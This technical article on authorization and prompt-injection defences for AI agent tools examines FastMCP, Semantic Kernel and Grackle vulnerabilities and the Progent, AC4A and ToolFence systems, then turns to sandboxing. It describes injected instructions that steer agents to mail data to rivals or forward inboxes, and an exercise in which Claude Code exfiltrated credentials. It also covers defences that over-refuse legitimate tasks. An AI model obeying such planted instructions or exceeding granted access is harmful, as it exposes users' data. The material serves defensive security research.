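Decorators are one of three common places for a check inside a tool server or agent framework. Another is a central filter, which is code that the framework runs around every call. FastMCP's `AuthMiddleware`, for example, applies the same guards to every tool on the server, both when tools are listed and when they are called. Semantic Kernel's function invocation filters can also read the call's arguments.

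The third place for a check is the function's own code. In FastMCP, a function can fetch the caller's token with `get_access_token()` and use it to allow or refuse the call. This allows the most specific rules. For example, `query_db` could use Maya's identity and the plugin's data to look up which sales regions she manages, and refuse queries about the others. But the rule isn't visible outside the function, so the framework can't use it to filter the list, and an administrator has to read every function to find out which ones have a check.

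A central filter checks every call, but it still needs a way to match each function to its rule. FastMCP offers tags for this, so a developer can label sensitive tools with a tag such as `admin`, and the central check `restrict_tag` requires certain scopes for any tool with that label. Tools without the label pass this check, so forgetting the label can leave a sensitive tool unprotected, just as forgetting `auth` can, even though the server has a central policy.

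### Semantic Kernel: a helper that became a tool

The vulnerability CVE-2026-25592, made public on 6 February 2026, is a flaw in registration. Semantic Kernel includes a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in an isolated cloud sandbox. The plugin's helper functions run on the host machine, outside the sandbox, and move files between the two.

Microsoft explains that in the .NET version, the download helper `DownloadFileAsync` had the `[KernelFunction]` marker by accident. The model therefore received it as a tool, along with its parameters. The `localFilePath` parameter sets where the function saves the file on the host machine, and the function did not validate it.

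The code relied on only a developer's program calling the helper. The missing validation was untidy but tolerable then, because the path came from trusted code. Once the marker was in place, the path came from the model, and so possibly from prompt injection, and the sandbox no longer kept an agent's files off the host. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10.

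A scope guard would have been a poor defence here. If Maya had been using the agent, an injected call would have carried her token, and she was allowed to use the plugin. The function should either have had a rule about the path or have been left off the model's list.

Microsoft's developers removed the marker, so a model can no longer call the function. For programs that still call it, they added a check that resolves the full path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. They also added opt-in protection for uploads, because the upload helper had accepted any path on the host machine and could copy private files into the sandbox.

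Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package contains the fix. For users who couldn't upgrade immediately, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) recommends a function invocation filter that checks the path in every call to the two helpers. A central filter like this could make up for the missing check without changing the plugin, but only after someone had discovered that the check was missing.

### Grackle: checks that some functions lacked

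Grackle is software that runs AI agents and organises their work into workspaces, tasks and sessions. It gives some agents a restricted token, which should let them change their own tasks and those of agents below them, but not those of their parent or neighbours.

Grackle's developers wrote the check for this into each tool separately. According to GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026), an advisory dated 2 July, several tools that change data lacked the check that related tools had. OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a machine-generated summary of the same advisory, lists five: `task_update`, `task_delete`, `task_resume`, `session_kill` and `session_resume`. A restricted agent could use them to delete another agent's task or end its session.

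In many systems, a second check further down would have limited the damage. Grackle's tool server, however, connected to the back end with the same full-access key whichever agent had made the request, and the back end didn't check callers. This made the tool layer the "sole authorization boundary", in the advisory's words. Tool developers had to remember the check every time, and nothing behind the tool layer could catch an omission.

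The summary lists two further weaknesses. Agents whose tokens named no workspace could read the tasks in every workspace. Grackle had code for revoking tokens, but only its tests ran that code, so a stolen token would have worked until it expired.

The same fault had already appeared in March. GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (2026) reports that two tools for searching and reading Grackle's knowledge store never received the caller's identity. An agent in one workspace could name another workspace in the arguments and read its contents. Grackle denies restricted agents any tool that isn't on an approved list, but both tools were on that list, so it gave no protection.

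The fix proposed in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30393* passes the caller's identity to both functions, following the pattern in the related function `knowledge_create_node`. This repairs the two functions but doesn't make further omissions less likely, and fourteen weeks later the July advisory reported five more. The proposed code also replaces a missing workspace with an empty string, which is safe only if the code that receives it treats an empty string as "no workspace" rather than "no restriction". The July advisory reported a similar confusion for tasks.

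The July advisory recommends adding the missing check to the five functions immediately, then moving enforcement into the dispatcher that receives every tool request. The dispatcher would refuse any call that targets a task or session unless the caller is the target itself or one of its ancestors. The rule would then apply to new tools without their authors having to add a check. On 12 July, GitLab still listed no fixed version and rated the severity 8.8.

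### FastMCP: a cache in front of the guard

The third failure happened on servers where the guards were present and correct. FastMCP's optional `ResponseCachingMiddleware` stores responses and reuses them when the same request comes in again. It caches both tool lists and the results of tool calls, although the MCP specification doesn't include tool call results among those a host may cache.

A request reached this cache before it reached the guards. If the cache had a stored answer, it returned that answer without running the guards. Otherwise, it passed the request on, the guards ran, and the cache stored the result. In versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.4, the cache key contained no information about the caller.

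Suppose Maya lists the plugin's tools and the intern does the same a minute later. The intern receives Maya's cached list, including `send_mail`. If Maya has also run a query that the intern's token doesn't permit, the intern can receive her rows if the intern's host sends the same query while the result is still cached. The function doesn't run again, so the intern can't use this to make the plugin do anything new. Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Authorization Bypass* (2026) describes the same sequence in general terms, with a broadly authorised caller filling the cache for a later, more restricted one.

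FastMCP confirmed the flaw in its release notes for version 3.3.0, of 15 May, which describe the change as "closing a gap where different users could see each other's cached responses". FastMCP's *Changelog* (2026) lists the change under security. Version 3.0.0 had come out on 18 February, so the gap was open for about three months on servers that combined caching with guards.

The developers had assumed that a guard on a function would run whenever somebody received that function's output, which is what complete mediation requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the results of earlier checks fits the case closely, although this cache stored the function's outputs with no record of the check.

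According to FastMCP's reference page, the key now includes the caller's access token as well as the method, the tool's version and the arguments. Callers without a token share one partition. Separating callers by token makes responses somewhat slower, because two colleagues with identical permissions no longer share cached results. A small gap remains because FastMCP lets a guard consult a database or an outside service. If Maya loses her permission there but keeps the same token, the cache can return her earlier results until they expire.

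Caching caused a similar problem again in September. Version 4.0.6 added a check to stop FastMCP's autocomplete feature from suggesting values for items the caller couldn't see. The check simulated list requests, and after a revision in 4.0.7, those requests could cause a response cache to serve hidden prompts to other clients. Version 4.0.8 removed the check and added tests for the problem, and all three versions came out on 23 September (FastMCP, 2026). A working version of the check returned in November.

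FastMCP also fixed ways around the guards that didn't involve caches. The changelog in its *v4.2.0* documentation includes an October fix that applied authorization to tools looked up by a hashed name instead of their ordinary one. Another October fix concerned resources, which are documents or data that a server offers for reading. Before that fix, a server could still serve a resource that a guard had denied if a template, a general address pattern, matched the resource's address. The same release made guards apply after transforms, the steps that rename or modify a tool on its way to the client.

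Each of these routes reached a protected item without running its permission check. A check attached by a decorator protects a function only on the code paths where the framework's developers remembered to run it. FastMCP's maintainers found and fixed these paths, but a smaller project with fewer people reading the code may have as many that nobody has noticed.

### Four rules, tested against the three failures

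Several design rules follow from these cases, but none of them would have prevented all three.

| Rule | Semantic Kernel | Grackle | FastMCP cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny a call if no rule exists for the function | Helps if rules name single functions | Helps if the dispatcher holds the rules | No help |
| Refuse to start with an unguarded function | Helps | Helps if guards are declared outside the function body | No help |
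| Include the caller in every cache key | No help | No help | Prevents it |
| Review changes to the set of registered functions | Helps | Helps if the list shows each guard | No help |

The first rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to functions. In the simplified code above, it takes one extra condition, which refuses the call if `tool.checks` is empty. How well the rule protects depends on whether administrators approve whole plugins or individual functions. It would have blocked the accidental download tool in Semantic Kernel's Python plugin if an administrator had approved only the function for running code, but not if they had approved the whole plugin.

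Default deny works in Grackle only after the developers move the permission rules out of the individual tools and into the dispatcher. While the other tools' checks are inside their own code, the dispatcher can't detect that `task_delete` lacks one. After the move, a tool without a rule stops working for restricted agents, and someone reports the problem.

Failing at start-up brings that complaint forward. The server goes through its tools before it accepts any requests:

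```python
for tool in registry.values():
    if not tool.checks:
        raise StartupError(f"{tool.name} has no guard")
```

A function that is open to everyone then needs an explicit marker, such as `auth=anyone`. A developer in a hurry can still add the marker wrongly, but a reviewer can find it with a text search, which wouldn't find a missing check. In Semantic Kernel, this kind of rule would probably have exposed the mistake on the first run, because nobody would have written a guard for a function that wasn't supposed to be a tool. FastMCP can load tools while a server is running, for example from another server, so the test has to run at each registration, not only at startup.

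A start-up test can show that a guard exists, but not that it works. Early test versions of FastMCP 3 accepted guards written as asynchronous functions, which Python developers use for slow operations such as database lookups. Calling such a function in Python returns an object representing the pending work, without running the function. Python treats that object as true, so every such guard let everyone through, according to the FastMCP notes for the first release candidate of version 3.0.0. An automated test that calls `send_mail` with the intern's token and checks that the call is refused would have caught this, whereas a test with Maya's token would have passed.

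If a cache sits in front of the guard, its key has to contain everything the guard's decision depends on. The cache can instead go behind the guard, so that the guard runs on every call and only the function's result is cached. Permitted callers can then share cached results safely, provided the function returns the same thing to all of them. `query_db` would fail this condition if it filtered rows by the caller's region.

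The MCP specification applies the same reasoning to caches outside the server. A server marks each cacheable response as public or private, and a cache must not share private responses between callers with different access tokens. A tool list that varies by user must be marked private. If a developer marks it public by mistake, a gateway may store Maya's list and give it to the intern without the server ever receiving the intern's request. The specification also requires servers to control access to each item and forbids them to rely on the label alone. FastMCP's client software is stricter about storage that several clients share. According to its reference page, a developer who plugs in a custom store has to specify a partition explicitly, so an omission is noticed before the store holds any data.

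The fourth rule requires people to approve the list of registered functions. The build process starts the server, writes out every tool's name, parameters and guards, and compares the result with the approved version. A reviewer must approve any difference. The list should be generated from the running program because the faulty marker in Semantic Kernel was in Microsoft's code, and a company using the framework could have reviewed every line of its own code without seeing it. A function named `DownloadFileAsync` with a `localFilePath` parameter would have been hard to overlook on the generated list.

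For Grackle, a column listing each function's guard would have shown blanks beside the five functions, but only if the other tools had declared their checks where the build process could read them. A comparison like this would not have caught the cache flaw, because the set of functions never changed. A test that listed the tools as Maya and then as the intern, with caching on, would have caught it. The reverse order would have missed most of the problem, because the intern's shorter list would have been cached first.

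### Decorators or one central policy

The best argument for decorators is that they put the check beside the code it protects. The person who writes `send_mail` knows what it does, and a reviewer sees the function and its check together. The check also stays attached if somebody renames the function or moves it to another server. A central policy that refers to functions by name can stop matching the code. For example, the filter that NVD recommends for Semantic Kernel depends on the names of two functions and of the parameter that holds the path, so a developer who renamed any of them could disable the check without noticing.

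Decorators can be missed because somebody has to remember to add the guard to each new function. Grackle's two advisories show the same omission in seven functions of one project. Scattered guards are also hard to audit. A company that wants to know what the intern can do has to check every plugin's source code, and it has to release new code to change those permissions. As with manifests, the company may also want a stricter rule than the plugin's developer chose.

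A central policy answers most of these objections. It covers functions that nobody has thought about yet, and an administrator can read it in one place and change it without editing the plugins. But it also concentrates the risk. The FastMCP cache was a central component that handled every request, and one mistake in its key exposed all the guarded functions behind it at once, whereas an omitted decorator usually exposes one.

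Central checks and a function's own guard work well together because FastMCP requires both to pass, so a careless plugin author can't grant more access than the central policy allows. A company running the sales plugin could set a central rule that refuses any function without an entry, and give the intern entries for `read_file` and `query_db`. The plugin's developer could then use decorators and checks in the function body for restrictions that require knowledge of the code, such as which regions a manager may query. If the developer forgets the decorator on a new function, the central rule refuses calls to it, and if they forget a check inside `query_db`, sales data is exposed only to people the company had already allowed to query it.

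## Rules about arguments and tasks

When a function check allows Maya's assistant to run `send_mail`, the model still chooses the recipient. Payments have the same problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but an attacker has planted instructions elsewhere to pay a different account. The intended call and the hijacked call both run `send_money` with the amount 100, and only the recipient differs. Li and colleagues, who built ToolFence, call this within-tool hijacking. A yes-or-no permission for `send_money` has to allow both payments or refuse both.

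Progent, AC4A and ToolFence each check what a call would do as well as which function it names. Progent compares the arguments with written rules, AC4A grants access to resources such as one month of a calendar, and ToolFence derives limits from the user's request. In all three, ordinary code decides calls that the rules cover, so injected text can't override that check, though it may still influence the person or system that writes the rules.

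### Progent: a policy for Maya's report

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy as a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. It can also specify a fallback for when Progent blocks a call. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern.

In simplified notation, a policy for Maya's March sales summary could look like this:

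```
allow query_db  when sql  == "SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales
                              WHERE month = '2026-03' GROUP BY region"
allow read_file when path == "/reports/templates/monthly.txt"
allow send_mail when to   == "tom@example.com"
```

Once the model has the figures, it proposes a message to Tom. Progent handles the call in four steps:

1. It collects the rules for `send_mail`.
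2. It puts any forbid rules ahead of the allow rules, so that a prohibition wins.
3. It fills in the actual arguments and applies the first rule whose conditions hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Here the recipient matches, so the message goes out. Suppose somebody has planted an instruction in the report template to send the figures to `sales@rival.example` too. The model proposes a second `send_mail` call, and Progent blocks it because the only rule for that function doesn't match. By default, the model then receives an error message that gives the reason, repeats the user's task and suggests trying other tools or arguments. A rule can instead have Progent stop the agent or prompt the user to decide what to do. The policy has no rule for `fetch_url`, so Progent would block every call to it.

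The `send_mail` rule leaves the body of the message open, so anything the model has read can still go to Tom. The `query_db` rule permits exactly one query, so Progent would refuse the same query with its conditions in another order. A looser pattern, such as any text that starts with `SELECT` and contains `FROM sales`, would also accept a query that adds the salary table with `UNION`. Even simple patterns need care, because one for `tom@example.com` also matches `tom@example.com.rival.example` unless it marks where the address ends. Argument rules suit addresses, amounts and folders much better than arguments that are small programs, such as database queries.

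A company can set a fixed policy that takes priority over the task's policy. Progent applies the company's policy first and consults the task's policy only for calls that the company's policy neither allows nor forbids. If the company forbids mail to outside addresses, no task policy can allow it. Company permissions are also final, which is easier to overlook. If the company allows `read_file` everywhere, the earlier rule restricting Maya's task to one template has no effect.

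### How Progent changes the rules during a task

Nobody will write a policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model draft one. Progent gives the model the request and the list of tools before any outside data arrives. This works when the request makes clear what the task needs, but requests often don't.

In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. After reading it, the agent needs three more tools, because the list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both the legitimate request for more access and the malicious one reach the agent as text in a tool result.

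Progent updates the policy in stages. After a tool call, a model first decides whether that kind of call could justify a change, without seeing the result. If it could, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, then compares the draft with the current policy. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, and *P*′ for the draft. If

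*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

the draft only narrows access, and Progent applies it automatically. If the draft allows even one call that the current policy doesn't, Progent treats it as an expansion and asks an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting.

Adding the three tools is therefore an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing. Adding `send_email` for the attacker would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

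This guarantee depends on the starting policy. Before the agent knew the user's Slack name, the policy allowed messages to anyone. If injected text had caused the model to fill in the attacker's name then, the solver would also have classed the change as a narrowing, and Progent would have applied it without asking. The change would give the attacker no new access, but the original policy already allowed the agent to message the attacker. An injection could also sabotage a task by narrowing the policy, for example by removing the rule that lets the agent write to Tom.

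### AC4A: permissions on resources

In Progent, a limit on reading the calendar has to appear in the rules for every tool that can read it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches the permission to the calendar itself, so it applies however the agent reaches the calendar, including through a web page in a browser.

Each application arranges its resources in a tree, such as years divided into months and days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with `read` lets an agent see every day in June 2026. A question mark in place of a value means any value. The sales plugin could have a similar permission for messages, such as `Recipient(tom@example.com)` with `create`.

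The application's developer supplies two functions for the check. A permission function takes the call with its actual arguments and returns the permissions it needs. A second function subtracts what the user has granted:

`resource_difference(Need, Have)` → `Remaining`

AC4A subtracts each granted permission in turn from the permissions a call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. In the paper's demonstration, the user had granted read access to June's calendar events. AC4A allowed a request to read June's events but refused a request for July's, because the grant didn't cover that month. It also refused to add an event on 29 June, because the grant covered only reading. For the sales plugin, AC4A would allow a message to Tom because nothing would remain, but would refuse a message to the competitor because no grant would cover the competitor's address.

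What happens after a refusal depends on a setting:

- **Ask**: the agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- **Skip**: the agent suggests a way around the resource, or asks how to proceed.
- **Infer**: a model drafts the permission, and the user decides.
- **YOLO**: a model drafts the permission and the system grants it. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as offering no security beyond a log.

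For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources, and it covers the forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent sees the page. Parts that match no entry stay visible. This is convenient for logos and headings, but it is the opposite of Progent's default, so a forgotten entry exposes data instead of blocking it.

AC4A trusts the developer's two functions completely. A decision is safe only if `Remaining` contains everything the grants don't cover. The paper also offers a weaker condition, that the function never returns anything outside the original need, but a function that always returned an empty set would meet it and allow every call. The permission function is just as easy to get wrong. The paper's sample for a calendar chooses the action from words in the endpoint's name, and treats any name without a word like "create" or "update" as a read.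 An endpoint called `delete_event` would need only read permission. For `query_db`, the developer would have to work out from the text of each query which records it touches.

According to Sharma and Grossman, AC4A's most significant practical limitation is the work of writing and maintaining these mappings. AC4A also can't yet set conditions on amounts, such as allowing only purchases under $200, and its permissions last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent edit one appointment, the agent may later be able to delete another on the same day.

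The evaluation of AC4A consists of two demonstrations, one with a tic-tac-toe game and one with an agent booking a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The researchers deliberately triggered forbidden requests, and AC4A blocked them. They didn't run an attack benchmark or measure task completion or delay, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works as designed but give little evidence of how well it would work in practice.

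### ToolFence: limits taken from the request

ToolFence uses a model separate from the agent to turn the user's request into limits before the agent reads any untrusted text. This model receives only the request and tool definitions that the host's operator has reviewed, so a malicious tool description can't affect the limits.

The model produces a list of what Li and colleagues call capabilities. They are entries in the host's own records, unlike a capability token, which travels with a request. Each entry names a tool, its effect, how many times the agent may use it and where each argument must come from:

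- An attested value must match one in the request, or in a trusted record that the host fixed in advance.
- A derived value must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session.
- A free value is up to the agent.

For Maya's task, the entry for `send_mail` would allow one message with any subject and body. The recipient is harder to specify because Maya gave only the name "Tom", so the address has to come from a trusted record such as the company directory.

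Before each call, ToolFence checks four things without consulting a model:

| Check | Question | Example of a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Has the task reached this step? | Mailing the report before the query has run |
| Evidence | Did earlier steps produce the information this step relies on? | Confirming one order with a code sent for another |
| Scope | Do the tool, effect and arguments match an entry? | Mailing the report to `sales@rival.example` |
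| Budget | Does the entry have uses left? | Mailing Tom a second time |

Progent's policy for Maya would have allowed the second message to Tom, because its rule has no counter. ToolFence reserves one of the allowed uses before it runs a call, so two agents can't both take the last one. It returns the use if the call verifiably didn't happen, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unclear.

A call that passes all the checks runs immediately. If a call breaks a limit, ToolFence denies it and tells the agent, which can return to the original task. Sometimes the list has no entry for a step, for instance because the first plan left out a search for a file that the user wants attached. A second isolated model then reviews the missing entry against the user's request. If it approves, ToolFence adds the entry, and the agent must propose the call again, which then goes through the usual checks.

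### What the tests measured

Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Its 97 user tasks are combined with planted instructions to make 629 test cases. An attack succeeds when the agent does what the planted instruction wanted. Li and colleagues found that 524 of these cases require a tool the user's task doesn't need, 85 reuse the same tools with different arguments, and 20 fit neither group. A low overall attack rate on AgentDojo therefore mostly reflects control over which tools the agent uses. On the 85 cases that test arguments, ToolFence kept attack success near zero, while a defence that only hides irrelevant tools did noticeably worse.

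Other groups have also tested Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a rerun on all of AgentDojo, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AgentDyn* on a new set of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that force an agent to change its plan midway. The remaining benchmarks in the table are Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent; MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions; and AgentLAB, which spreads an attack across several records. Where the table gives two figures, the first is without the defence and the second is with it.

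| System | Tested by | Benchmark and model | Attack success | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi, He and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Shi, He and colleagues | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3%, 3.9% | Little change |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 3.8% with Progent | 60.8% with Progent |
| Progent | Li, Wen and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 6.7% |
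| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | MCPTox, Qwen3-max | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

The two figures in each cell are comparable, because the same researchers ran the same model on the same tasks. Progent's 1.0% on AgentDojo can't be compared with ToolFence's 0.0%, because the models and attacks differ. The ToolFence figure averages six ways of wording the injection, while the Progent researchers left out two injection tasks they considered unrealistic and corrected the scoring of a third by hand. The ASB figures aren't comparable either, because ToolFence's version adds instructions planted in the agent's memory. Li and colleagues compared ToolFence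 with many other defences, but not with Progent.

Results for Progent alone also vary with the policies each group used. The policies released with Progent didn't cover the three AgentDyn agents, so *Agent-Sentry* (2026) used its own policies for a comparison.

A defence can look stronger than it is when it is tested only on a fixed set of attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. Against agents running GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. Progent held up well and reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, but several filters that look for suspicious text did much worse than their earlier scores had suggested. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence only on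 fixed attacks, and the ones from AgentLAB had been optimised against a different model, so ToolFence has not yet been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

One of the ToolFence researchers' own experiments shows how much the argument checks contribute. On ASB with the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with all of ToolFence's checks and 24.0% of the time without the checks on where arguments come from. A second experiment tested 285 unauthorised calls. Checking only the tool let 89% of them through, and adding the other checks reduced this to 1.75%. This result is less informative than it looks, because most of the improvement came from the stage and budget checks, and the researchers had added calls to the test set specifically to break those two limits.

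There is little evidence on delay. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, a stricter system that tracks where every value came from, took 81.7 seconds. The Progent paper gives no timings. Progent checks each tool call without a model, but it needs extra model calls to draft and update the policy, and these probably cause most of its delay.

### Can a model be trusted to write the policy?

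*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states the main objection to Progent, which is that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. People make mistakes when they write policies, and a model that updates them may loosen them after reading a hostile tool result. The objection also applies to AC4A's inferred permissions and ToolFence's reviewer. Designers have three replies, each with mixed evidence.

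One reply is to show the policy writer only trusted input. On AgentDojo, Progent's first policy, which the model drafts from the user's request, cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5% with no later updates. But the request has to contain enough information. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that fix every argument, requests that leave some arguments to outside content ("pay the bill in this file") and requests that leave the action itself open ("do all the tasks on my to-do list"). With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, attacks on the open-ended kind succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. Progent kept all three at or below 11%. On many of the open-ended requests, it did so by allowing only tools that read, which would also stop an agent from doing the tasks on the to-do list.

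Trusted input can also contain a value the attacker chose. All five unauthorised calls that got past ToolFence's full set of checks came from one banking task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number was where ToolFence checks for it.

A second reply is to let later updates narrow access but never expand it. Progent's solver enforces this reliably, but the headline result of 1.0% doesn't test it. Shi, He and colleagues measured that figure with an approver that accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore never blocked anything, and the figure was low because injected text seldom misled the model that writes the policy. The researchers also tried injections aimed at the update step, including one that told the model to permit whatever tools the attack needed, and these raised attack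 success only marginally. An approver that refused every expansion did slightly better on security, but it also prevents an agent from taking any step that the first policy missed.

ToolFence drops this restriction and lets its reviewer add access during a task with no person involved. On the same ASB test with Llama 3.3 70B, Li and colleagues found that agents under attack completed 44.3% of their tasks with the reviewer and 35.8% without it, compared with 40.1% with no defence at all. Removing the reviewer barely changed attack success on that test. The risk of letting the reviewer add access appears on AgentLAB, where an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a malicious step looks necessary to the task. Li and colleagues say the reviewer may then approve an entry that is too broad.

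The third reply is to have people review the rules. When a person checked Progent's first policy and every expansion of it, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow `send_money` without a limit on the recipient. Ordinary users, who accept most permission prompts, would probably do worse.

Shi, He and colleagues argue that the burden is light because only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. That figure probably won't hold for less predictable work. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting, and those tasks are the most likely to need new access.

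### Calls refused by mistake

Most tasks in AgentDyn are of that kind. All 60 require a change of plan and include a helpful instruction from outside, such as a request on a web page to log in first. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, and the agent has about 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

With Progent, agents running GPT-4o completed 6.7% of these tasks, down from 53.3%. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the policy model struggled to assign the right access across so many tools, and its errors accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. The attack success rate of 1.7% is less impressive given how little the agents were still doing. CaMeL is the extreme case, with no successful attacks on AgentDyn and no completed tasks.

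The size of the drop depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent cut completed tasks from 51.7% to 25.0%, a large drop but not a collapse. All of these models are now old, and a stronger one would probably write better policies. Li, Wen and colleagues also cite Progent under an earlier title, so they may have tested an older version. Still, Progent cut completed tasks by at least half in their tests, although it had seemed to barely reduce them on AgentDojo.

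ToolFence did better on this point but was tested more narrowly. It accepted all 227 legitimate calls in the experiment with unauthorised calls, and it reduced task completion by between 1.3 and 4.3 percentage points across the four benchmarks in the table. Li and colleagues describe AgentDyn in their paper but didn't test ToolFence on it, so nobody knows whether its reviewer can handle tasks that change course this often.

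Wrongly refused calls also weaken security, because a company whose reports keep failing is likely to widen the rules or switch them off. The company can avoid most wrong refusals in Maya's monthly report by writing the rules once, by hand. The recipients and the sales table hardly change, so a strict rule on `send_mail` will rarely block a legitimate email. The rule on `read_file` could be looser, because one that is too tight breaks the report whenever somebody renames a template. The company can't write rules in advance for a request such as "deal with whatever Tom asks for in his email". A model would have to write them during the task, partly from text supplied by Tom or someone posing as him.

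## Enforcing a grant beneath the plugin's code

Progent and ToolFence check a request before it reaches the plugin, but they can't control what the plugin's code does next. A call to `read_file` with the path of Maya's report template would pass any sensible rule, but the function could then open the payroll folder as well. FastMCP's guards leave the same gap because they only control whether a function starts.

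A check in the same process as the plugin is weaker still. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes several open-source tools whose plugins run with the application's full privileges, so a buggy or malicious plugin "could break everything or leak private data". In Python, a malicious plugin could replace the check with a function that always returns true.

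An outside boundary doesn't depend on the plugin's cooperation. An ordinary program can open a file or a network connection only through the operating system's kernel, which can block the request. Anthropic notes in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that such a limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The boundary also helps when a user unknowingly submits a malicious request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs. Limits derived from the user's request, like ToolFence's, would be a doubtful defence here because the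 user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped the theft, by hiding the credentials file or blocking the upload.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a program on the user's ordinary operating system while the kernel restricts it. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux. Its `srt` command can wrap all of Claude Code or a single MCP server. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the runtime is still a beta research preview.

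Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the same runtime, and works like this:

- Files: a command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. By default it can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords, so the user has to list the ones to hide.
- Network: on Linux, the command runs in a network namespace, a separate view of the network with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks direct connections. In both cases, traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares each hostname with a list of allowed domains.
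- Subprocesses: any program that the command starts is under the same limits.

The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, so turning on the sandbox does not restrict the sales plugin. To restrict the plugin, the company would have to start it through `srt` or run all of Claude Code inside a boundary.

`query_db` might then stop working. Most database drivers ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, which fails even if the database's host is on the allowed list. Anthropic's workaround for shell commands with this problem is to exclude them from the sandbox, but excluded commands have no file or network limits.

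Several of Claude Code's defaults put uninterrupted work ahead of isolation. The built-in sandbox is off until somebody enables it, and even then commands run unsandboxed if a required package is missing. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can propose running it again outside. The user often sees a prompt first, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks, and a company that relies on the sandbox should, because neither follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

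The boundary must also protect the files that configure the host. A restricted process that could edit them might add an MCP server, which the host would start without restrictions next time, so the runtime blocks writes to many of these files. On Linux it lists the files to block only once, at launch, and doesn't cover any that appear later, for example in a code repository the agent downloads.

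The sandbox's own code can be faulty too. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-66479* describes a bug in versions of the runtime before 0.0.16. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network restriction, so the setting meant to be strictest could leave the network open.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers such as AgentBound's normally share the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over the system inside it must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

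Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because users who don't write code can't be expected to judge shell commands. Code inside the machine can access the folders the user selects, while the user's credentials stay outside.

Local MCP servers also ran inside the virtual machine at first, but Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the machine broke the software they relied on, and some needed to connect to local processes such as databases. Administrators now decide which local servers to allow, as they do for other software. The sales plugin, installed locally in Cowork, would therefore run outside the virtual machine.

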